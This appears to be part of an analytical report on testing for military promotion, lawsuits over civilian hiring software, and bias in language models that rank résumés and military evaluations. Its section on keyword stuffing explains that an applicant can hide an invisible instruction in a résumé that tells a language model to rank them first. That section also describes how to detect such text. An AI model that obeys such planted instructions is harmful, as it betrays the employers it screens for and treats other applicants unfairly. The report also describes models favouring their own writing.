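### The Joint Warfighter Evaluation

Less than a year after the Army cancelled CAP, the Pentagon began designing another test. On May 20, 2026, Hegseth ordered that promotion criteria focus on "joint warfighting ability", meaning the ability to fight alongside the other services. Eight days later Anthony Tata, the under secretary for personnel, set up a team to design the evaluation. Task & Purpose reports that Tata's memo named operational analysis, communication and decision-making as the skills to assess.

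The services already had a proxy for joint ability. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 requires officers to serve in a joint assignment, currently for at least 22 months, before they can become generals or admirals. Katherine Kuzminski of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Task & Purpose that people can treat this requirement as "box checking". Having held a joint assignment also partly reflects earlier selection, because the services compete for a good number of joint positions, according to a 2019 RAND finding cited by Stars and Stripes (2026). A test of how an officer handles a joint operation would be closer to what the Pentagon wants to know than a record of 22 months in a joint assignment.

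Hegseth announced the finished plan on September 22. Colonels and Navy captains seeking their first star will plan and make decisions in simulated combat. The test has six versions, one for each service and one for the Joint Staff, ranging from online simulations to in-person wargames, according to Human Events' *Pentagon to require testing for generals before promotion* (2026). Tata had asked for a "standardized" method. Separate versions make sense because an admiral and an Army general fight differently, but scores on different versions can't be compared without a common set of tasks. If an Army colonel on the Joint Staff takes that staff's version, even the Army's board could be comparing scores from two different tests.

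AI's role in the tests is unclear. Davis (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Battlefield Test to General Officer Promotions*, a short summary of a report in The Hill, lists "AI-enabled evaluations" as a format alongside written exams and digital wargames. This could mean that software plays the enemy. In that case, a candidate who discovers that the software always defends a bridge too heavily can win by exploiting that flaw, so assessors should replay some winning plans against human opponents. It could also mean that software marks the answers. A program trained on assessors' past marks would copy their preferences, and it could penalise unfamiliar wording, as AutoCSL did.

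### What the board will do with the result

Oliverio reports that the new evaluation supplements the existing promotion process and that boards will start to consider it in the fiscal 2027 cycle. Hegseth said it would "stratify" officers, which suggests a ranking or a set of tiers. A written account of how each officer approached the problem would give boards more to weigh but would take longer to read.

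A test that only supplements the file can still have more influence on the ranking, because most candidates have excellent files and their file scores will be close together. Suppose a board gives the file 80% of the weight and the test 20%, and the standard deviation of the scores is 0.1 points for the files and 1 point for the test. The file then contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 points of spread to the final score and the test contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the test would have two and a half times as much influence on the order. The test's designers would therefore have a large say in who becomes a general.

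Fifteen members of Congress sent Tata a letter on July 27, the day the design team's options were due (Office of Rep. Cisneros, 2026). They asked for the team's names, the legal authority for the committee overseeing it, and the role of serving generals and admirals in approving the criteria. They also objected that the committee's chairman, Stuart Scheller, had left the service at a lower rank than the officers to be tested. Scheller is a former Marine lieutenant colonel whom the military court-martialled after he publicly criticised the withdrawal from Afghanistan.

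The objection to Scheller's rank is weak, since an expert in testing doesn't need to have been a general. The question about who approves the criteria is much better. Hegseth called the evaluation "an objective equalizer", and giving candidates the same scenario does remove some luck. But the designers decide which decisions earn points. If they reward bold attacks, the scoring will consistently penalize a colonel who would sensibly wait for supplies.

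Scott (2026), in *Pentagon To Launch Battlefield-Style Evaluation For General Promotions Under Hegseth*, expects observers to ask whether the test will add objectivity or concentrate power over promotions. If scores were fixed before anyone saw the promotion list, it could be harder for Hegseth to keep blocking promotions without giving reasons, because Congress could ask why a high scorer was no longer on the list. But if the office blocking promotions also controlled the scoring, it could just as easily use the test to justify its decisions afterwards.

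### Are direct tests better than files?

Scheller gives a good reason to test officers directly. He told Fox News, in remarks quoted by Human Events, that officers learn that what counts is "making sure their boss thinks they're the best". Every label taken from evaluation reports reflects this effort to impress the boss. A wargame avoids the problem because the candidate's boss doesn't score it.

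But CAP addressed the same fault more directly by asking officers' subordinates. The skills announced for the new evaluation don't include how an officer treats subordinates, and a colonel who plans a campaign brilliantly in a simulation could still treat them badly.

Files also cover many years of real work, including slow tasks such as training a unit or repairing a bad one, which a test lasting a few hours or days can't match. The Army said in a written statement to Congress that it promotes people for aptitude and performance "in the roles they are assigned to perform" (Stitt, 2023).

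The shortness of a test matters because performance varies from one problem to the next. Testers describe this with reliability, the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of a test. If a single scenario has reliability r, a test made of k similar scenarios has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If scores on different scenarios correlate at 0.3 on average, a test with one scenario has a reliability of 0.3, a test with four has 0.63, and a test with eight has 0.77. A single wargame would therefore be a poor basis for ranking colonels, however realistic it felt. Several shorter scenarios would be better, and they could include the supply, personnel and alliance problems that take up much of a general's time.

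Adding scenarios takes more time. If each of CAP's 2,000 candidates had spent one working week on the assessment, it would have taken 10,000 working days a year, not counting the assessors' time. This is a lot compared with a board that spends minutes on each file. A week per candidate still seems reasonable for choosing a battalion commander, because the choice affects several hundred soldiers, but it would be hard to justify for every promotion to captain.

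Coaching is a more serious threat because companies will soon sell preparation for a test that decides careers. Some preparation is welcome, since colonels who practise planning against a thinking enemy may get better at it. The Pentagon could distinguish this improvement from memorisation by mixing old scenarios with new ones of equal difficulty. If the average score rises from 60 to 70 on the old scenarios but only to 62 on the new ones, about eight of the ten points come from familiarity with the old scenarios.

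A high score can also come from a skill that only resembles command. The US Army War College, which educates future senior leaders, tested commercial AI models using the format of its final oral examination, and no faculty member failed any of them. The models had never led anyone, so a pass is much weaker evidence of leadership than of strategic knowledge and fluent argument. An evaluation based on written answers or an online discussion would have the same limit. The examination may still be useful for officers, because someone who explains strategy well has often thought hard about it.

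Direct tests are useful where doing a job well depends on skills that superiors rarely see, as long as the force treats the score as one more proxy. CAP's mix of methods was a better design for this than a wargame alone, because candidates who had rehearsed for the panel were still judged by their former subordinates.

### Checking a file-based model against a direct test

A developer who has both file-based scores and direct test results can look for errors that wouldn't show up when checking the model against past board decisions. Suppose a model gives 100 infantry officers and 100 intelligence officers about the same score from their files. If 60 of the infantry officers and 80 of the intelligence officers then pass the direct test, the model may be underrating intelligence officers. The test might instead be too easy for them, perhaps because it rewards analysis, so the developer should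 check whether the gap appears in several parts of the assessment. A gap in both the subordinates' ratings and the reasoning tests would be stronger evidence of underrating than a gap in only one.

Testing officers is a much weaker check on the model when the model decides who takes the test, because any strong officers it rejected won't appear in the results.

Screening also distorts the results for those who remain. Suppose file scores and test scores correlate at 0.5 among all eligible officers, and both follow a bell curve. If the Army tests only the half with the better files, the correlation in that half drops to about 0.33, because the officers' file scores now differ less. A developer who didn't allow for this would underrate the model and still have no information about its most damaging mistakes.

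As with rejected files, the remedy is a random sample, but here the sampled officers would take the test. If one in ten rejected officers could pass, testing 40 of them, using 40 of CAP's 2,000 yearly places, would have found at least one who could pass about 98.5% of the time.

The Army could still use CAP's old records to check the algorithm's cut-off without testing anyone new. Before the algorithm was used for screening, people chose which officers to invite, and they probably invited some whom the algorithm would have screened out. The Army could run the algorithm on the old files of everyone invited and see how the officers below the cut-off did at CAP. Those officers would not be a random sample, since a human board had liked their files. But if many of them passed, the Army would have good evidence that the cut-off excludes capable commanders.

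The new evaluation offers a broader check if every eligible colonel takes it, because no model would have screened the candidates for that round. The Army has still selected these colonels by their files for two decades. Their results could show whether a model ranks them sensibly, but not whether officers passed over as captains or majors would have made better generals.

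## Failures and lawsuits in civilian hiring software

Software sorts far more job applicants than soldiers, and more of the results are public. Reporters have described an abandoned experiment at Amazon, and a federal court is considering a lawsuit that could cover millions of applicants. Economists have run randomised trials in which software chose or interviewed applicants better than people did.

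### Amazon's recruiting model

In 2014, Amazon began building programs to score job applicants. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that a team of about a dozen in Edinburgh made 500 models, each for a specific job type and location. The models learned from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men, and gave each candidate one to five stars.

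By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for technical jobs favoured men. The models gave lower scores to résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. They gave higher scores to résumés with verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but it couldn't be sure that other terms weren't having the same effect. This is the usual weakness of "fairness through unawareness", and it was worse here because the models recognised about 50,000 terms, far too many for anyone to judge one by one.

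Besides showing bias, the models often recommended unqualified people, and their results were almost random, according to Dastin's sources. One likely reason is that the models gave little weight to common skills, such as knowing a programming language. A skill that nearly every past applicant had doesn't help tell those applicants apart, but a programmer still needs it.

The number of terms may also have made the models less reliable. If none of the 50,000 terms had any connection with success, about 2,500 would still pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance. Splitting the data among 500 models left each with fewer résumés, which made these chance correlations harder to detect. The US Army could have the same problem if it trained a separate screening model for every branch to protect military intelligence officers, because small branches have few reports to learn from.

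Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Nobody has shown that any woman lost a job because of the tool.

Goodman argues in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an American Civil Liberties Union article, that a tool that looks for résumés like the old ones is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the existing workforce. This fairly describes what happened at Amazon, but a later trial found that a model trained on a company's past decisions can also favour unusual candidates.

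### A rule against older tutors

A program can discriminate without learning from data. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, sued the company. The EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, shutting out more than 200 qualified applicants. One applicant got an interview only after reapplying with a later date of birth. iTutorGroup denied the allegations but agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle the case.

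An engineer could find a rule like that by reading the code and fix it by deleting a line. People often cite the case as a warning about AI in hiring, but it offers little evidence about models trained on past decisions, where no one has written such a rule.

### How Workday is said to screen applicants

Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued it in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through its platform and getting none of them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises his allegations. One employer turned him down for a job that closely matched his existing contract work there. Another rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. His résumé didn't state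 his race or age, but it listed his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

Mobley and the other plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. The best-documented tool is Candidate Skills Match. It extracts the skills from a job posting and from an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch it on or off. Workday gained two more tools when it bought HiredScore in 2024. Spotlight rates how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests people for open jobs.

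The plaintiffs say that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing staff. But Workday told Fortune (2025) that its AI only compares the qualifications in an application with those the employer has asked for, and that it isn't trained to use or identify race, age or disability.

If Workday is right, Candidate Skills Match differs from Amazon's models and AutoCSL because it doesn't copy earlier selections. It could still treat some groups worse. An older applicant might use a skill's name from twenty years ago and get a lower match than a younger applicant who uses the posting's term, much as military intelligence officers lost points for their raters' wording.

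### What the court has decided

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday go ahead on disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it harms a protected group disproportionately and the employer can't justify it. She rejected the claims that Workday had discriminated on purpose.

Workday argued that these laws didn't apply to it because it only supplied software. Lin disagreed because the laws cover an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants. At the hearing she raised the example of a vendor that secretly builds a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employer wouldn't know, so if the vendor were exempt, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. But Workday would not be liable if its software merely applied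 criteria that the employer had chosen, like a spreadsheet that someone sorts by age.

*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. The order did not decide whether Workday's tools are biased, because the plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations at this stage. More than 15,000 people have since joined the claim.

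In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to HR Dive. In July she refused to let Workday appeal early on that point, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there.

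The June ruling also allowed one plaintiff's claim about indirect signs of disability to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, mention medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment as examples, and Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) adds employment gaps. Military files have gaps too, since an officer who spends months recovering from an injury may miss a rated report. A model that has learned to score gaps negatively could lower that officer's score without any medical data.

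Private plaintiffs now matter more in such cases because the federal government has cut back its own enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement.

### What remains unproved

As of December 2026, no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The plaintiffs must show a significant gap between groups, identify a specific practice and prove that it caused the gap.

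A long run of rejections is weak evidence that hiring software is faulty or discriminatory. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about 7.6 per 100 applications. If every application had that chance, only about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But chances vary widely. If one application in 100 succeeds, as can happen with sought-after office jobs, about 37% of people who apply 100 times would get no offers.

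The plaintiffs asked the court on September 14, 2026 to certify a class action. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's November 10 reply, in which the company argues that recruiters at each employer made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the age claim. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert offered no opinion on causes and did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged doesn't contain it.

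One of Workday's arguments is weaker than it looks. The company points out that the applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. But if the feature cut an older applicant's chance of an offer from 2% to 1%, the expected number of offers from 112 applications would fall from about two to about one, a difference that no single applicant would notice.

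The same two groups of employers could provide a much better test. If the share of interviewees who were over 40 fell from 40% to 30% after the 112 employers switched on the feature, but stayed the same at the other employers, that would be strong evidence against the feature. Researchers would need the applicants' ages, or a substitute such as graduation year, and the date each employer switched on the feature.

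Workday has tested its tools for bias, but the results are secret. A magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. The three lawyers recommend that other companies arrange their testing the same way. This is sensible legal advice, but an armed force that wants soldiers to trust its software would have to publish its tests.

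The court will hear arguments on March 9, 2027 about whether the applicants can sue as a group.

### When language models rank résumés

A large language model can score a résumé without training on an employer's past decisions. This avoids copying one company's habits, but the model may have picked up other preferences from its training text or its developer's later adjustments.

Researchers usually test for such preferences by changing only the name on a résumé, so any average difference in score must come from the name. The results conflict, even about which groups benefit.

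Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that rank documents by how closely their meaning matches a job description. The next three studies used chat models. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, asked five models to score applicants for entry-level jobs. Rozado (2025), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between a man and a woman, and showed each pair of résumés twice, with the names swapped the second time. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models realistic details about the employer and asked them whom to interview.

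| Study | Size of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Over 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions | White-associated names favoured in 85.1% of comparisons, women's names in 11.1% |
| An and colleagues | About 361,000 résumés | Higher scores for women, lower scores for Black men; hiring chances shifted by about 1 to 3 percentage points |
| Rozado | 22 models, 70 professions | The woman chosen 56.9% of the time |
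| Karvonen and Marks | Several commercial and open models | Black candidates favoured over White ones and women over men; interview rates up to 12% apart |

Part of the conflict probably comes from the type of model. Developers train chat models to avoid offensive or prejudiced answers, and some may have overcorrected. Models that only compare meanings get less of that training. But An and colleagues also found a penalty for Black men in chat models, so the type of model can't be the whole explanation.

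Karvonen and Marks found that telling a model not to discriminate worked in simple tests but failed once they added a description of the company or told the model to be very selective. Neutralising the patterns inside the model that corresponded to race and sex was more reliable, and usually brought the gap between groups below 1%. An armed force using such a model would therefore need to test it with the exact instructions its boards will use, and again after every update. Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

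Rozado also found that models picked whichever candidate was listed first almost two-thirds of the time. This effect is larger than the preference for women and easier to fix, because the software can show each pair in both orders and discard choices that change.

A small bias can affect many people. If 10,000 members of one group apply and the bias lowers their chances by two percentage points, about 200 of them lose a place. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* reports that many applicants now use AI to tailor their résumés to the screening software.

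Workday and the US armed forces both stress that people make the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how well this protects against biased advice. They had 528 people choose among applicants, some with advice from a simulated AI that favoured one race. People working alone or with unbiased advice chose applicants of each race about equally. Those who got strongly biased advice followed it in up to 90% of cases. The participants were volunteers with nothing at stake. A colonel on a promotion board might be more careful, but is also short of time.

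### Trials in which software did better

None of the studies of names can show whether a model finds good workers, because nobody hired the applicants. Testing that requires trials that follow people into the job.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment firm that was hiring customer service staff. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision from the interview and a standard test. Applicants the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be in the job after 30 days. When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI.

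The last two gains are nearly equal, so people who started work after an AI interview were about as likely to stay for a month as those who started after a human one. The firm found more suitable people among the same applicants, but there is no sign that they were better suited than its usual recruits. The AI also gathered information but didn't rank anyone, so the trial is better evidence for structured interviews, which are closer to the Army's cancelled command assessment, than for scoring files.

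Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested a screening model for a technology company. The model had learned from the company's own past decisions, as AutoCSL did from the Army's. Yet its picks were 14% more likely to pass interviews and get an offer, and 18% more likely to accept. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The interviewers didn't know which candidates the model had chosen. The model also selected more candidates with unusual backgrounds, such as those without a referral from an employee.

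Cowgill's explanation is that human screeners are inconsistent. If they usually reject people from little-known colleges but occasionally interview one, a model can learn from how those few performed. Promotion boards are also inconsistent, but the "up or out" system gives a model fewer such cases to learn from.

Managers who overrule a test don't always improve on it. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. With the test in place, new staff stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often hired lower scorers over higher scorers had staff who left sooner. Length of stay is only one part of job performance, so these managers may have been looking for something else. Even so, an army should track what happens to officers it adds to a list by override, rather than assume that every override corrects a mistake.

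### One employer and one file

These trials covered jobs that thousands of people do and measured results that appear within weeks or months. An army chooses a few hundred battalion commanders a year and may wait a decade to learn whether it promoted the right captains. The trials' methods apply to armies better than their numerical results do, and would suit large enlisted specialties best.

A wrong rejection does more harm to a soldier than to a civilian applicant, because the soldier has only one employer. Suppose each of ten companies wrongly rejects a good applicant 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same software with the same cut-off, the chance could be as high as 20%. Workday's market share makes this a real concern for civilians. In the military, two boards normally decide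 whether a captain can stay. With the same 20% error rate and independent mistakes, both would wrongly reject one good captain in 25. If both relied on one model that was given nearly the same file each time, the figure could approach one in five.

Soldiers also have fewer ways to discover an error. The tutor could test iTutorGroup's software by changing a date of birth, but an officer can't submit a second version of an official file. A bad evaluation report also normally stays in an officer's record and can lower the officer's score at every later board, whereas a civilian applicant can leave a bad year off a résumé.

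Armed forces have much better data than companies for finding such errors. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics*, note that companies keep employee records private and that many studies of those records don't discuss sex or race. The plaintiffs' expert in the Workday case had no data on age. The US services know the age, sex and race of everyone they consider, and keep each person's records from first posting to last. They can send a model thousands of copies of old files with only the name or date of birth changed, and compare the scores within days. They can also follow officers whom one board passed over and the next promoted, whereas a company can rarely follow an applicant it rejected.

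## Evaluations and applications written with AI

Civilian job applicants now use AI to tailor their résumés to screening software. Soldiers have less control over their files because their superiors write the evaluation reports, but those superiors can now use chatbots too. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial language models for official work. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Google's Gemini came first and that ChatGPT and Grok followed on August 31, 2026.

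### How common AI drafting is

GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). That total doesn't show what they used it for, and the Pentagon appears to have published no count of evaluation reports written with AI.

The evidence that AI is used to write evaluations is mostly informed opinion. A first sergeant told DefenseScoop it would be naive to think sergeants and officers weren't already getting AI help with them. In Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, describes leaders across the services using chatbots for evaluations, awards and counselling statements. A survey might undercount the practice, since Burke cites research by the AI company Anthropic in which many employees hid their use of AI at work.

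Pentagon staff can also build specialised tools easily. They made more than 103,000 custom AI agents in under five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Many were probably experiments, since the agents averaged about 11 sessions each.

An Army sergeant built an evaluation tool called VECTOR on another official platform. DefenseScoop's *Meet VECTOR* describes a message that circulated in early 2026, advertising VECTOR as a tool that would help write reports and use past board data to show soldiers how they compared with their peers. The Army suspended VECTOR within days for a compliance review and said the tool had never had access to sensitive historical data. If a tool did have such data, a rater could game evaluations with almost no effort by rewording a draft until its predicted score went up.

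### What the services permit

The Coast Guard has given the clearest permission to write with AI, though for awards. Its *Deployment of Government Developed Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), a service-wide message, suggests using Microsoft's Copilot Chat to draft "routine correspondence, reports, or award citations".

The Marine Corps opened GenAI.mil to everyone in January 2026 but did not approve it for personally identifiable information, according to its *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026). A fitness report names the Marine it describes, so a rater would have to remove identifying details before pasting it in. The service's broader rules, *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), discourage commanders from banning such tools and require users to check the output and label any document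 that AI helped to write. They don't mention fitness reports.

The Navy Department told its organisations to move to GenAI.mil by April 30, 2026, ExecutiveGov reports. The Army is keeping its own chatbot, CamoGPT, alongside GenAI.mil, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026). Two Army raters may therefore use different models to write evaluations of competing captains.

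### What the prompts ask for

Unofficial prompts give a better idea of what the tools produce. IrregularChat Wiki's *Evaluation AI Prompt* has the model turn the rater's bullet points about a sergeant into the senior rater's comments. The comments must open with a strong statement of the sergeant's quality and ranking, compare the sergeant with peers, recommend schools and jobs, and end with a confident call for promotion. They must also match the tone of the rating.

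Boards rely on the senior rater for a separate opinion and on the comments for information beyond the box rating, and this prompt could remove both. Comments written from the rater's bullets mostly repeat the rater's, so if the rater has misjudged the sergeant, both parts of the report will contain the same mistake. Matching the tone to the rating also makes the text repeat the box, and AutoCSL would then have little basis for distinguishing officers who have the same boxes. A senior rater who adds personal observations before using the prompt would avoid much of this.

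Award prompts are also standardised. IrregularChat Wiki's *Award Bullet AI Prompt Template* asks for an action, its impact and its result in at most 84 words. Another unofficial collection, *marine prompt library*, tells users to check drafts for inflated language and "AI-tells" (signs that a machine wrote the text). Unlike removing inflated language, removing these signs makes a citation's origin harder to detect without making the citation more accurate.

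### When drafting tools make reports fairer

Some raters write badly, which puts their subordinates at a disadvantage. In the Air Force survey, more than a fifth of officers named their supervisor's writing skill as their main concern. Justin Lynch of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop a tool that "levels the playing field a little bit" could reduce bias.

Reports written without AI can also be careless. Burke recalls that his first award for a completed Army posting arrived two years late and had clearly been written for another officer, with his name swapped in. A chatbot that turned a few true facts into clear sentences would have served him better.

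Whether a tool helps depends on what it evens out. Suppose a narrative's score is the sum of two unrelated parts, the rater's opinion of the officer and the rater's writing skill, and both vary equally. The score then correlates with the rater's opinion at 0.71. If a tool shrinks differences in opinion to a fraction *a* of their old size, and differences in writing to a fraction *b*, the correlation becomes:

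a / √(a² + b²)

| | Differences in opinion that remain (a) | Differences in writing that remain (b) | Correlation with the rater's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Tool corrects the prose | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| Tool praises everyone | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

In this example the tool improves the score whenever *a* is larger than *b*. If a rater asks a chatbot only to correct a draft, the result should keep most of the rater's opinion. Asking it to write strong comments from a few bullets could erase much of that opinion, because nearly everyone will get a confident recommendation. The coded phrases that boards once read as signs of real enthusiasm would then also appear in reports by lukewarm raters.

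Some differences in writing will remain, because some raters will use the tools better than others. Burke finds that a chatbot can produce a mediocre draft in seconds, but turning a good draft into an excellent one takes knowledge of the subject and skill with prompts. An officer whose rater lacks that skill could still be at a disadvantage.

The Air Force has tried to reduce the advantage that good writers have, without using AI. In 2022 it replaced bullet points in award nominations with plain-language statements so that readers could understand performance "correctly and equitably", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *AF to launch narrative performance statements for award nominations*. Plain forms and light editing carry less risk than asking a model to write the judgement.

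### Do language models prefer their own writing?

If a language model also scores the reports, it may favour text that a model wrote. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this with 2,245 real résumés from before chatbots were common. They had nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama, write a new opening summary of typical human length for each résumé, based on the rest of its contents. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one, presented in random order, and chose the stronger.

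Xu and colleagues measured bias as the share of times a model chose its own summary minus the share of times it chose the other one. After they adjusted for measurable features of the writing, such as length and tone, the five largest models had biases of 67% to 82%. A bias of 82% means the model chose its own summary about 91 times out of 100. The smallest model showed no significant bias.

The models could have preferred their own summaries because those summaries were better, and a statistical adjustment might not capture every difference in quality. So the researchers asked 18 people to judge a sample of the pairs. The three models in this check still tended to choose their own summaries when people preferred the human one. The preference was generally weaker but still present when the models only revised a person's summary.

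Models showed much less consistent preferences between their own text and another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 percentage points after the adjustment, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. None of these preferences was statistically significant when human judgements were the standard. An officer may therefore be at a greater disadvantage if the rater writes without a chatbot than if the rater uses one whose text the ranking model favours less.

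To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each round, a model chose four of ten résumés, which included a human-written and an AI-written version for each of five candidates. The AI versions were 23% to 60% "more likely" to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. Elsewhere the paper uses "more likely" for differences in percentage points, so the 60% figure could mean that AI versions took about 2.5 of the four places, or about 3.5.

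The advantage of applications written in the model's own style would probably be smaller among real applicants, whose experience differs. When the facts are identical, even a slight preference for that style can lead the model to choose it nearly every time.

### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues tried telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. They also tried a majority vote among the model and two small models that showed little preference for their own text.

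| Model | Original bias | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote looks much better, but much of its effect could come from added randomness. If the two small models had chosen at random, they would have outvoted the large model a quarter of the time. That alone would have cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 41%. A force that used this remedy would have to check both that the panel chose AI text less often and that it could still recognise a stronger officer.

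### What carries over to military boards

Xu and colleagues found in an experiment that several language models preferred AI-written résumé summaries. They also cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which algorithmic writing help improved jobseekers' résumés and increased hiring. That research shows that writing help can change who gets a job, but it does not show whether such help would lead a promotion board to choose better or worse officers.

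No armed force appears to have published a similar test on evaluation reports, so any effect on boards is an inference. The effect would also depend on the scoring software. AutoCSL is a random forest, which doesn't generate text, so it can't give higher scores to writing that resembles its own. It could still score AI-written reports higher if chatbots often used phrases that past reviewers liked. RAND's PReSS has the same weakness because it weights phrases. Neither the Army nor the Air Force has said whether its newer experiments use a language model.

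The models in the study are also old by the standards of late 2026, and none was a version of Gemini or Grok. Very short narratives may give a model little style to recognise. The median human summary in the study was 50 words long, while a former officer said senior raters' comments average 18 words. Chatbots may lengthen those comments, since the unofficial evaluation prompt asks for four or five lines.

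For AI to give some candidates an advantage, its use must also be uneven within one competition. If every captain's rater uses the same tool in the same way, all the scores may rise together without changing the order. Differences between the services matter little because each runs its own boards. The Army would have more reason to worry if infantry raters used chatbots heavily and intelligence raters, who handle more classified work, did not.

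### Keyword stuffing and hidden instructions

Some civilian applicants try to influence screening software more directly through keyword stuffing, which means filling a résumé with terms from the job advertisement, whether or not those terms reflect real experience. They can hide the extra words in white text on a white background, where software will read them but a person won't.

An applicant can use the same trick against a language model by adding an instruction in invisible text, such as one to rank the applicant first. This can work because the model receives the employer's instructions and the résumé together as text, and may follow a command in the résumé as if the employer had given it.

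The tricks that work depend on the scoring method. Repeating a keyword does not raise a score with PReSS or with Campion and colleagues' software, though adding a new high-scoring term would raise a PReSS score. Neither method follows instructions, so both would only count the words in a hidden command.

Military files are harder to manipulate because superiors write and sign the evaluations. There appears to be no public case of a soldier hiding instructions in a promotion file. Visible keywords are more likely, given MyBaseGuide's advice to airmen on wording. A force could guard against hidden text by converting each document to an image, reading the words back from the image, and investigating any that appear only in the original file.

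### Data that would show the effect

A small experiment could measure *a* and *b* directly. A force could give 100 experienced raters the records of the same ten fictional captains and ask each rater to rank them privately. Half the raters would then write the captains' narratives alone, and half would write them with a chatbot. Board members and the scoring software would try to recover each rater's private ranking from the narratives. If they did better with the chatbot group's narratives, the tool would be improving communication, and if they did worse, it would be obscuring the raters' opinions.

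Analysts could use real files to test whether narrative scores still predict later performance. They could compare scores from before and after the AI writing tools arrived with later results that don't come from evaluation reports, such as direct tests or ratings by subordinates. Comparing officers with the same boxes ticked would isolate what the text adds. A narrower spread of scores would not by itself show harm, because it could mean that writing skill now matters less.

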